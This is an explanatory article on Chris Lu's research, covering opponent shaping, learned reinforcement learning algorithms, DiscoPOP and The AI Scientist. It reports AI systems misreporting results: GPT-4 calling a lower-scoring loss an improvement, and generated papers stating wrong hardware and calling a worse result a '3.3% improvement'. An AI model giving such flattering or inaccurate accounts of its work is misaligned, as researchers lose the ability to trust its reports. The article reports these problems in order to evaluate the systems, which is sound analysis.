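# Chris Lu, The AI Scientist and the automation of AI research

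## Who is Chris Lu, and how did he study agents that influence other learners?

Chris Lu is a machine learning researcher best known for The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry a research project from first idea to finished paper. He came to it from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Much of his earlier work was about what happens when several learning agents share an environment and change one another's behaviour, and whether a search process can invent learning algorithms that people would otherwise design by hand. His Discovered Policy Optimisation is an algorithm found this way.

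Lu graduated from the University of California, Berkeley, and then worked as a researcher at the robotics company Covariant. In October 2021 he began a doctorate at Oxford under Jakob Foerster, whose group is called FLAIR. He started internships at DeepMind in June 2022 and Sakana AI in May 2024, then joined OpenAI full-time in October 2024. That is the latest dated entry on his website, which lists him as a researcher at OpenAI working on open-ended systems and automated AI research. Cong Lu, one of his fellow first authors on The AI Scientist, is a different person.

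An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its actions. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, with an outer loop improving the procedure that an inner loop uses to train. Open-ended search keeps producing new and varied results instead of stopping at one fixed goal. Opponent shaping, the subject of most of Lu's early papers at Oxford, means acting so as to influence what other learning agents will learn, though the "opponent" may well end up a partner. Lu had already worked on another multi-agent problem with Qizhen Zhang, Animesh Garg and Foerster. Their paper, *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* (2021), deals, as the title indicates, with modelling and exploring an environment centrally for a group of agents.

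### Why learners that ignore each other defect

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Lu and his co-authors use, both score −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting therefore earns a player one extra point whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Repeating the game changes the incentives, because players who remember the last round can reward and punish each other. The classic way to do this is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A self-interested player does best against tit-for-tat by cooperating throughout.

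If players remember only one round, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of "naive learners" on this game. A naive learner repeatedly makes small changes to its own policy to raise its own reward. It treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, so it doesn't account for how its own behaviour affects what the other learns. Over 50 runs the pairs averaged −1.98 a round, which is nearly constant mutual defection. A randomly initialised opponent does not punish defection reliably, so each learner can raise its reward by defecting more, and once one player does so the other has even less reason to cooperate.

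LOLA, the remedy in that paper, adds the term. A naive learner uses gradient ascent to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²), its expected reward given its own parameters θ¹ and the opponent's parameters θ². A LOLA agent instead increases V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its expected reward after the opponent has taken one learning step Δθ². The opponent learns from playing against agent 1, so that step depends on θ¹ and agent 1 can differentiate through it. The result is the ordinary gradient plus a correction. The correction is the product of how much agent 1's reward changes with the opponent's parameters and how agent 1's parameters affect the opponent's learning step. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of runs and averaged a reward of −1.06.

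To write down Δθ², though, the agent needs a model of how its opponent updates, and LOLA assumes the opponent is a naive learner. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents train together. Timon Willi and colleagues, in *COLA* (2022), call the agents' behaviour "arrogant", because each assumes it can steer the other without having to adapt in turn. LOLA also looks only one step ahead, and its second derivatives are noisy when agents must estimate them from samples. Foerster and colleagues showed that an agent can infer its opponent's parameters from the opponent's play instead of reading them directly, although the agents then cooperated less. Even so, the agent still assumes that its opponent is a naive learner.

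### Model-Free Opponent Shaping

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), introduced M-FOS, a method that works without a model of how the opponent learns. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole course of training as a meta-game in which each move is a full episode of the underlying game. The state is the pair of policies that the two players used in the last episode, the action is the policy that the shaper (the agent using M-FOS) chooses for the next one, and the reward is whatever the shaper earns in it. The opponent learns in its own way between moves, and that learning is part of how the meta-game's state changes.

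Training runs in two loops. In the inner loop, both players start from random policies and play an episode. The opponent then updates its policy by its own rule, while the shaper's meta-policy, a small neural network, takes both current policies as input and outputs the five probabilities that the shaper will use next. After 100 rounds the meta-episode ends. In the outer loop, an optimiser adjusts the meta-policy to raise the shaper's total reward over the meta-episode, and the process starts again with new random policies. Because the total covers many of the opponent's updates, a policy that lowers the shaper's reward now can still raise the total if it teaches the opponent a habit that benefits the shaper later. The team tried two general-purpose optimisers: PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population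 of networks and keeps the best.

M-FOS is model-free in the limited sense that it needs neither a formula for the opponent's learning rule nor derivatives through it. In these small games, it still has access to the opponent's current policy, and it trains by playing a great many times against freshly reset copies of the same kind of learner.

The table gives average scores per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Lu and colleagues report them.

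| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS (genetic algorithm) and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS (PPO) and LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The shaper drives the naive learner's score down to −2.14, below the −2 that the learner could guarantee itself by always defecting. The shaper plays tit-for-tat until the learner has become cooperative, then alternates between an extortionate policy and outright defection. The learner's policy swings back and forth in response but lags behind, because a single gradient step does not find the best reply.

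To check that explanation, the team built an opponent without this weakness. It sees the shaper's next policy and computes its best response with a thousand gradient steps. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. It had found an approximation to zero-determinant extortion, a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered mathematically in 2012. An extortioner enforces a linear relationship between the two players' scores that favours itself, so the victim gains by cooperating more, but the extortioner gains even more. As far as Lu and colleagues knew, no learning algorithm had found zero-determinant extortion before.

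The result against LOLA calls for more caution than the headline suggests, because the paper's main results use the better of two optimisers for each pairing, and only the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The PPO version settled close to mutual cooperation. This is consistent with the original LOLA paper, in which Foerster and colleagues found no gain from exploiting LOLA with higher-order gradients but noted that global search, which includes genetic algorithms, had yet to be tried.

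In self-play, where M-FOS trains against another M-FOS agent, the pair reached near-perfect cooperation through policies that largely resemble tit-for-tat. This result came from both the method and the training schedule. Because the outcome of independent learning in such games depends heavily on where it starts, the team first paired each M-FOS agent only with naive learners, then gradually raised the share of M-FOS partners to 100%.

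M-FOS also lost once, to LOLA in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and both lose 100 points if neither swerves. LOLA quickly committed to going straight and M-FOS gave way, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When the team let M-FOS learn its opening policy too, instead of starting at random, M-FOS won by 0.5 to −1.5. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96.

### What the later papers fixed and found

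LOLA's good results came mostly from policies simple enough to write as a short list of probabilities. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), including Lu, showed that LOLA often fell back into defection when neural networks represented the policies. The problem is that LOLA takes its steps in the space of parameters, so two networks that behave identically but have different weights can behave differently after one update. Proximal LOLA instead searches for the policy with the highest reward after the opponent responds, minus a penalty for how far the agent's behaviour has moved. In one setting of the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents with neural networks cooperated after mutual cooperation only 41% of the time, compared with 99% for agents using an approximation to proximal LOLA. In longer versions of the game, the proximal LOLA agents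 also defected against an opponent that always defects. The method takes a lot of computation, because the exact update is usually intractable and the approximations need many simulated games.

M-FOS also had a scaling problem. Lu and his colleagues had tested it only on small matrix games and the Coin Game, in which two players on a grid gain a point for any coin they pick up, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), again including Lu, found that a shaper needs to remember both history, meaning what has happened in the current episode, and context, meaning how the other player has changed from one episode to the next. M-FOS split these between two networks. Their method, Shaper, keeps both in one recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes.

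They tried Shaper on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players move around a grid, collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and then interact according to what they hold. Shaper scored 22.44 per episode and its naive co-player 21.49, while two naive learners playing each other got 5.56 each. Shaper achieved this by picking up nearly all the tokens early on, especially the "defect" ones, which left the other player holding mostly "cooperate" tokens and earning reward for using them.

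The same study found two problems with the Coin Game as a benchmark. The positions of players and coins often reveal what a player has just done, so an agent with no memory can appear to track its partner's behavior. A skilled shaper can also take every coin first, so a beginner never gets the chance to learn. Both problems somewhat weaken the original M-FOS result on that game, where the shaper scored 44.26 and its PPO opponent scored −24.62.

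*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which Lu co-authored, proves an upper bound on how many samples a simplified version of M-FOS needs when it stores its values in a table. In one form of the result, the bound grows as (|S||A|)^(2nh), where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs in the underlying game, n is the number of players and h is the length of remembered play. For Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each extra remembered step multiplies the bound by 16. The result does not prove that a neural network needs as many samples. Still, the researchers could test it only on a simplified, one-shot Matching Pennies, because anything larger needed too much memory.

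The number of players is in that exponent, so larger groups look more demanding. *Leading the Pack* (2023), by Alexandra Souly, Willi, Khan, Lu and others, extends shaping to more than two players. Advantage Alignment, a newer approach by other researchers, avoids the meta-game. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes it, the method keeps ordinary reinforcement learning and changes only how much credit an action gets. Actions that help another agent get extra credit when the shaper's own past has gone well, and actions that hurt that agent get extra credit when the shaper's past has gone badly. This builds something like tit-for-tat into the learning rule, and the method works with more than two agents.

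### Influence through messages alone

With Willi, Alistair Letcher and Foerster, Lu also studied how little power over a learner is enough to shape it. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022), presented at ICML in 2023, an adversary can only add a message to what a "victim" observes. The message depends only on the state of the environment and doesn't change its rules or rewards. The team considered whether the adversary could raise or lower the victim's reward during training, and whether it could steer the victim towards goals of the adversary's choosing after training. A learner that already sees the full state gains no information from the messages and could ignore them, so any influence the adversary has must come from how the victim learns.

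### Cooperation or exploitation

Neither M-FOS nor Shaper rewards cooperation for its own sake. The meta-policy maximises one agent's total reward, and whether the other agent gains or loses depends on the game and on what kind of agent it is. Shaper raised both players' scores in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the plain repeated version, it scored −0.1 while its naive co-player scored −2.8, which is close to total exploitation.

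Khan and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that shaping "can be used for good and bad", and argue that in the more complex grid games it tends towards more prosocial outcomes than naive learning. Whether their Coin Game results support this depends on whether one looks at the combined score or at each agent's score. Shaper and its co-player had a higher combined score than two naive learners, 1.28 against 0.73, but the co-player itself scored −3.35.

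The M-FOS self-play result suggests, reassuringly, that shapers can cooperate with each other, but those agents had trained together. Khan and colleagues also took shapers trained only on naive learners and had them play each other in the grid game. Two copies of Shaper did fairly well, scoring 16.48 each. Two copies of the Good Shepherd, a simpler shaper without memory, scored zero, which is worse than two naive learners do.

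Cooperation between the agents can also harm people. Zhao and colleagues point out that pricing algorithms that learned to reciprocate would in effect be colluding at customers' expense. A method that reaches tit-for-tat more reliably would make such collusion more likely.

Practical difficulties are probably the main limit on misuse. A would-be manipulator needs to practice repeatedly against a good enough copy of its target, and the published demonstrations are in small games. Researchers are already looking beyond those games, however. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes M-FOS as a case study, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies opponent shaping to agents built on language models. Lu and colleagues suggested that M-FOS might one day shape trading models, recommendation systems and "any system trained on real-world data". Such systems keep learning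 from data that outsiders help to produce, so a shaper could influence them without access to their code.

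## How can search, and then language models, invent learning algorithms?

The two training loops of M-FOS can also search for learning algorithms. The outer loop proposes a learning rule, the inner loop trains agents from scratch with that rule, and the agents' final score guides the next proposal. In Lu's first work of this kind, each proposal was a slightly altered neural network. Two years later, a language model wrote each proposal as Python code.

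### Evolution strategies

Suppose φ is the list of numbers that defines a learning rule, and F(φ) is the average reward an agent earns after training with that rule. One way to raise F is to compute its gradient by differentiating through every step of training. This is cumbersome when training is long, and the usual shortcut, differentiating through only part of the run, biases the gradient.

Evolution strategies don't need that derivative. The outer loop adds random noise to φ to make n variants, φ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise and σ sets its size. It trains an agent with each variant, then moves φ in the direction (1/nσ) Σ F(φ + σεᵢ)εᵢ, which is a sum of the noise vectors weighted by their agents' scores. Testing both εᵢ and −εᵢ makes the estimate less noisy. The method works however long the inner loop is, and all the variants can train at once, but it needs a very large number of training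 runs.

### Discovered Policy Optimisation

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (NeurIPS 2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues used evolution strategies to look for an improvement on PPO.

PPO updates an agent's policy using two numbers for each action the agent has tried. The advantage, A, is how much more reward the action brings than the old policy would earn on average from the same situation. The ratio, r, is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The agent should raise r when A is positive and lower it when A is negative, but it estimated A under the old policy, so a large change can make the estimate unreliable. PPO therefore removes any benefit from raising r above 1 + ε when A is positive, or lowering it below 1 − ε when A is negative, where ε is a fixed limit.

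In *Mirror Learning* (2022), Kuba, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Foerster had defined a large family of algorithms that includes PPO. Each one picks the new policy that maximises expected advantage minus a penalty, called the drift, for moving away from the old policy. The drift must never be negative, and both it and its slope must be zero when the policy stays the same. If these conditions hold, the policy is guaranteed never to get worse with an update and to converge to the best one. The guarantee applies to exact updates, but agents with neural networks estimate advantages from samples and take a few approximate steps.

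PPO's drift is the average of ReLU((r − clip(r, 1 ± ε))A) over the old policy's actions, where clip limits r to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Lu and his colleagues computed the drift with a small neural network instead. The network had no constant terms, and its eight inputs were simple functions of r and A that equal zero when r = 1, so its output was also zero there. A last step subtracted a tiny constant and applied ReLU, so the drift was never negative and was flat around r = 1. Every network the search could produce was therefore a valid drift. The team also added PPO's drift just before the last step, so the search began close to PPO.

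They ran the search on a single task, Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. There were 672 generations of 32 candidates, about 21,500 in all, and each training run lasted 30 million time steps. The whole search took two days on four V100 graphics processors (GPUs). The team called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO).

Starting the search near PPO helped a great deal. A second search, LPO-Zero, began from scratch and ran for two days on 350 workers, each with its own TPU chip. The resulting network had something like PPO's clipping, but only for negative advantages, and performed much worse than LPO.

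To find out what LPO had learned, the researchers plotted how strongly it pushed an action's probability up or down for each combination of r and A. Two patterns stood out:

- **Rollback.** When an action looks bad and its probability has already fallen well below the old value, LPO pushes the probability back up. The agent keeps trying actions that seem poor for now.
- **Cautious optimism.** When an action looks good, LPO weakens the push gradually as r grows, and it stops chasing the most extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors.

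Both patterns spread probability more evenly over the actions, and LPO's policies stayed more random than PPO's throughout training on Ant. The plots also had sharp spikes near r = 1, but adding these to a formula didn't improve its performance, so the team left them out as probable artefacts of the network.

The formula they wrote down from the two patterns is Discovered Policy Optimisation. Its drift is the average of f(r, A), where:

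- if A ≥ 0, f = ReLU((r − 1)A − α tanh((r − 1)A/α)), with α = 2
- if A < 0, f = ReLU(log(r)A − β tanh(log(r)A/β)), with β = 0.6

tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large, so the penalty is negligible for small changes and grows for larger ones. Differentiating the whole objective recovers both patterns. If A = 1 and the action's probability has already tripled, 42% of the original push to raise it remains, whereas PPO would leave none. If A = −1, the push reverses once the probability has dropped to about 56% of its old value.

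Lu and colleagues compared the three algorithms over ten random seeds in Brax, the physics simulator that includes Ant. LPO and the formula both beat PPO on most tasks, even though the search had used only Ant and the settings had been chosen for PPO. They also ran all three on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, again with settings tuned for PPO. The main weakness they acknowledge is that the search may have exploited details of Brax's PPO code, which its developers wrote to run quickly rather than to learn from few samples.

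In an award entry for the paper, Lu and colleagues wrote that the algorithm or a later variant "could plausibly become the next widely-used standard Deep RL algorithm". There is little sign that it has, but it remains a subject of research. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) covers LPO in its background on the field. Google DeepMind has since published another learning rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*, and a programmer's forum post, *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, offers a version for the PyTorch library. Without a direct comparison, it is hard to say how far DiscoRL surpasses Lu's algorithm.

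### Making thousands of training runs affordable

Reinforcement learning programs traditionally simulate the environment on an ordinary processor, train the network on a GPU, and copy data between the two. For the 2022 search, Lu's team put everything on the GPU and did many complete training runs in parallel. In 2023, Lu released this approach as a library, *PureJaxRL*, which uses JAX, a Python tool that compiles code for GPUs and similar chips. Lu lists PureJaxRL with The AI Scientist as his best-known work.

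A single PureJaxRL run is about 10 times faster than CleanRL, a standard PyTorch implementation. The gain is much larger when agents run in parallel, since one GPU can train 2,048 PPO agents in half the time CleanRL takes to train one, a speedup of about 4,000 times per agent. Lu measured this on two simple tasks, balancing a pole and playing a miniature version of the game Breakout, and the documentation doesn't specify the GPU. Training only one agent gives just the 10-fold speedup, but evolution strategies can use nearly all of the larger one because they need thousands of agents.

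*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), which had Lu among its lead contributors, did the same for environments with several agents. On a machine using one RTX 4090 GPU, a single PPO training run on a simple task with moving particles was 14 times faster than with existing libraries. Parallel runs on that task were up to 12,500 times faster per run. With QMIX, an algorithm for cooperating agents, JaxMARL completed 1,024 runs in 198 seconds, while the older PyMARL library took 70 minutes for one.

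Parallelism accounts for most of this too. With a single copy of the particle environment and random actions, the JAX version ran at 5,500 steps a second, against 83,000 for the original. With 10,000 copies on an A100 GPU, it reached 40 million. The 31-fold speedup reported for StarCraft-style battles compares two different programs, the team's simplified game, SMAX, and a benchmark that runs the full StarCraft II engine. Rutherford and colleagues caution that gains are smaller for methods that learn from stored experience, because these cannot use as many parallel environments.

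### Other parts of learning to search for

Because training runs took little compute, Lu and his co-authors could apply the same idea to other parts of the learning process. One concern was whether a learned rule works outside the tasks that produced it. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), led by Matthew Jackson, introduced GROOVE, which selects its training environments adversarially. GROOVE scored higher than LPG, an earlier learned algorithm, on 39 Atari games and lower on 17, but both performed worse than the best human-designed algorithms. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024), Jackson, Lu and others modified LPO and LPG so that their learned rules could change during training.

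*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024), led by Alexander Goldie, introduced OPEN, which learns the optimiser, the part of training that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2022), led by Robert Lange, used search to learn an evolution strategy, which is itself a search method.

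A system that learns how to learn can get better at that too, but each further level would normally need another learning loop around the last. In *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023) proved that, in a simple setting, evolving a population improves every level implicitly. They found that the higher levels improved time-series forecasts. An agent can also adapt by keeping its experience in memory instead of changing its weights, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), led by Lu, did this with state space models, a kind of network suited to long sequences.

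Two projects shifted focus from the learning rule to the environments that a search explores. *Kinetix* (2024), by Michael Matthews, Michael Beukman, Lu and Foerster, trains general agents on an open-ended range of physics-based control tasks. In lecture slides, Foerster presents it as a step towards a "foundation model" for decisions that can attempt new tasks immediately and improve with further training.

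ASAL, from *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) by Akarsh Kumar, Lu and others, searches for lifelike simulations and uses a model trained on images and text to judge videos of them. It can look for a simulation that matches a description, one that keeps producing new things, or a varied collection of simulations. It found previously unseen lifeforms in two well-known systems, Lenia and Boids. People still had to write the descriptions. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model that proposes a new target after each round.

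### DiscoPOP: a language model writes the loss function

By then, Lu, Chan and colleagues had already asked GPT-4 to invent loss functions for training other language models on human preferences (*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, 2024). A loss function gives the number that training is meant to reduce.

Each prompt in the data has two answers, one of which a human rater preferred. Direct Preference Optimization, the established method, trains on these pairs without first building a separate model of what people like. It compares the model in training with a fixed reference copy. For each answer, it takes the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model to its probability under the reference. The difference ρ is this value for the preferred answer minus the value for the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical,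 so ρ = 0. The loss is log(1 + exp(−βρ)), which falls as ρ rises, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Other methods replace this loss with a different function of βρ, so a new method can be found by finding a new function.

The team gave GPT-4 the code and scores of several known loss functions. GPT-4 returned its reasoning, a name and a Python function for a new loss. If the function failed a basic test, the program sent back the error message for GPT-4 to try again. Otherwise, the program trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the new loss, which took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives answers to 80 multi-turn questions a score out of 10. The program then added the result to the prompt for the next attempt. The team evaluated about 100 candidates this way.

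In one run, GPT-4 added a margin to the standard loss, then tried a variable margin, and then tried a sum of two known losses. These scored 7.71, 7.52 and 7.74, all below the standard loss at 7.89. GPT-4 still wrote that the sum had "slightly outperformed" the standard loss, so its stated reasoning doesn't reliably explain why the search worked. The scores do seem to have helped, since in a smaller trial on image classification, when GPT-4 received no scores, its proposals were worse and it didn't refine its earlier ideas.

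The loss that the team named DiscoPOP is:

f = (1 − σ(βρ/τ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · exp(−βρ), with τ = 0.05

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the formula blends the standard loss with an exponential one and gives the exponential more weight as ρ grows. At ρ = 0 the two have equal weight and the loss is (ln 2 + 1)/2, or about 0.85, compared with 0.69 for Direct Preference Optimization.

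The DiscoPOP loss has an odd shape near that point. With β = 0.05, it reaches a local minimum at ρ ≈ −2.37, climbs to a local maximum at ρ ≈ 1.44, and then falls steadily. Training starts on the climb, where reducing the loss on a pair means making the preferred answer relatively *less* likely. Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip may catch pairs with unreliable labels. In a set of film reviews, only 1.35% of training pairs lay between the minimum and the maximum, and the two answers in those pairs were much closer in quality than in other pairs. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the dip improves training.

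The table compares Direct Preference Optimization with four of the discovered losses. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4's own, and the adjusted score corrects for answer length. The last column is the percentage of summaries that the judge preferred to ones people had chosen.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted | Summaries |
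|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference Optimization | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 88.27 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 87.63 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 88.54 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 | 15.55 | 85.03 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 84.71 |

The improvement on AlpacaEval is modest. The unadjusted scores each have a standard error of about one point, so DiscoPOP's two-point lead over the standard method could be partly chance. A publicly released model trained with Direct Preference Optimization also scored 14.73 on the adjusted measure, almost the same as DiscoPOP. The researchers picked DiscoPOP partly for its unusual shape and after seeing how all the losses did on these further tests, so its results there somewhat overstate how good it is. PADLL did at least as well in every column and is much simpler. It is the standard loss times 0.9, halved whenever ρ is negative.

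DiscoPOP is also sensitive to β, which the search had fixed at 0.05. When the team trained a small model to write positive film reviews, DiscoPOP generally earned more reward than Direct Preference Optimization at moderate values of β. But at β = 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and at 2.5 and above its training collapsed. GPT-4's original code also used β inconsistently, which the researchers corrected by adding τ. They say that relying on GPT-4, a closed and costly model, also limits reproducibility.

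These results come from 2024 models, and it is unclear whether other methods have since adopted or overtaken DiscoPOP. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead learned a loss on simulated robot tasks and then transferred it to language models. The paper suggests that the two approaches could be combined.

### What the language model changed

In the 2022 search, people had to decide in advance what form a learning rule could take, including the network's eight inputs. GPT-4 could write any code that turned four log-probabilities into a loss, and it could draw on published ideas as well as its own earlier attempts. About 100 candidates were enough, compared with about 21,500 for LPO, though each of GPT-4's required training a far larger model. GPT-4's candidates also lacked the mathematical guarantees that Lu and his colleagues had built into every LPO candidate.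 A basic test checked that GPT-4's code ran, but it missed the misuse of β.

People still set the objective. Lu and his colleagues chose MT-Bench as the score to maximise, but the loss function that scored highest on it, DBAQL, did worse than the standard method on both AlpacaEval and summarisation. The researchers needed further tests and their own judgement to decide against it.

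## How does The AI Scientist work, and how good are its papers?

In the search that found DiscoPOP, GPT-4 wrote only the loss function. The AI Scientist also gives language models most of the other work. The first version, from 2024, starts from a template, a small piece of working code that people supply. The template-free version, from 2025, writes its own starting code.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which covers both versions of the system, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026 with four joint first authors. Its list of contributions credits Chris Lu with conceiving the original idea and structure, building the first working system and leading the template-based version. Chris Lu also designed and ran the evaluations in the original preprint. Cong Lu co-initiated the project and had the idea of using a software engineering agent to carry out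 the experiments. Robert Lange conceived the automated reviewer and coded core parts of it, and Yutaro Yamada coded the tree search and the template-free version. Chris Lu is fifth author, and not a joint first author, on the preprint for that later version, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025).

### The 2024 pipeline

The template in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a small, standard training run, such as teaching a small language model to imitate Shakespeare. It comes with plotting code and a blank conference paper.

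People also supply one or two seed ideas, such as changing the learning rate. The language model then adds about 50 of its own to an archive, and is given the earlier ones each time to avoid repeats. For each idea, it writes a title and an experimental plan, and rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, feasibility and novelty. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to ten rounds and drops the idea if it finds a paper that overlaps too much.

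Next, an open-source coding assistant called Aider edits the template to carry out the plan. It runs up to five experiments, each with a two-hour limit. If the code crashes, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. After each experiment, it writes notes on the results and revises its plan. Aider then fills in the blank paper section by section from the notes and plots, with up to 20 rounds of searching for references. Finally, the automated reviewer, a separate language model pipeline, scores the paper by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

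In the full design, finished papers and their reviews go back into the archive so that later ideas can build on earlier results. This is the open-ended part of the system, and it resembles the way GPT-4 was given the scores of its previous loss functions. In the published runs, however, the team generated all the ideas before any reviews came back so that the experiments could run in parallel. This didn't lower average scores, but it left untested whether the system can build on its own findings.

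### One run and one paper

One set of runs studied diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The template trained very small models to produce two-dimensional points that form shapes, including a dinosaur and a pair of crescent moons. In the run with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system generated 51 ideas, classified 49 as novel and turned 38 into complete papers. The automated reviewer gave these papers a mean score of 3.82 out of 10. The highest score was 6, about the average for papers that NeurIPS accepts. The run cost about $250, or less than $7 a paper.

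This was the most productive of Sonnet's three runs. In the other two, Sonnet finished 20 of 52 papers on language modelling and 25 of 51 on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Some of the language modelling experiments had impressive results only because the code let the model see the text it was supposed to predict.

Lu and colleagues examined one diffusion paper, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", in detail. It proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for local detail, and learning how much weight to give each at every step of noise removal. The system wrote the code, adjusted the weighting after poor early results and designed a new plot to show how the weights changed. On the dinosaur dataset, the estimated distance between the generated points and the real ones fell by 12.8%,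 from 0.989 to 0.862. The team checked the paper's main numbers against the experimental logs and found that they matched.

The explanation for the improvement is much weaker. The local branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but the code gave it only the first two numbers of that version, so it got no more dimensions than before. The researchers suspect that the network worked as a "mixture of experts", with the two branches specialising in different cases. The second branch also makes the network bigger, which could account for some of the gain.

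The paper listed the hardware as V100 GPUs. The experiments ran on H100s, but the system had no information about which GPUs were used. The paper also called the result on the moons a "3.3% improvement", although the distance rose from 0.090 to 0.093. The automated reviewer rejected the paper with a score of 5, and its only comment related to the coding error was a request for more detail about the enlarging step. The team compared the work to that of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not fully understand why it succeeded.

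### How far can the automated reviewer be trusted?

The team read only some of the papers closely, so most claims about their overall quality depend on the automated reviewer. It writes five reviews of each paper, and a further step combines them into one decision, much as a conference's area chair would. The researchers tested it on papers submitted to another leading conference, ICLR, which publishes its decisions. To measure human performance, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged about 10% of the submissions.

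The table combines results from the 2024 preprint and the *Nature* paper. The false acceptance rate is the share of papers the conference rejected that the reviewer accepted, and the false rejection rate is the share of papers the conference accepted that the reviewer rejected.

| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
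| GPT-4o (2024) | ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| o4-mini (2026) | ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| o4-mini (2026) | ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so reviewers who make opposite mistakes can get the same score. The human reviewers rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, but accepted few that it rejected. On the 2025 papers, which o4-mini can't have seen in training, the automated reviewer accepted about half of those that the conference had rejected. False acceptances are the more serious mistake for a system that produces many weak papers.

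Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the human and automated figures also come from different conferences and pools of papers. The accepted ICLR papers in the test were final versions, which their authors had a chance to improve after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. That may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

The reviewer's decisions depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. The team tested this by adding a positive or a negative instruction to its prompt, as reported in the *Nature* paper's supplement, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) include in their copy of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. The positive instruction raised the false acceptance rate from 0.45 to 0.88, while the negative one lowered it to 0.18, close to the human figure, with almost no change in balanced accuracy. The high rate of false acceptances therefore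 comes largely from how the team set up the reviewer, and a score means little without knowing which reviewer gave it.

The supplement's figures for the 2024 papers support this. For Sonnet 3.5 on diffusion models, the supplement lists 37 papers with a mean score of 2.97 and a top score of 4, compared with the original mean of 3.82 and top score of 6. The 2024 preprint had said that the system could produce papers above a top conference's acceptance threshold, as judged by its own reviewer, but no paper from that run comes close to the threshold by the later scores.

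### An outside evaluation

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the template-based version on a topic of their own, reducing the energy that recommendation algorithms use. They wrote a template around a simple film recommender and ran the system with GPT-4o.

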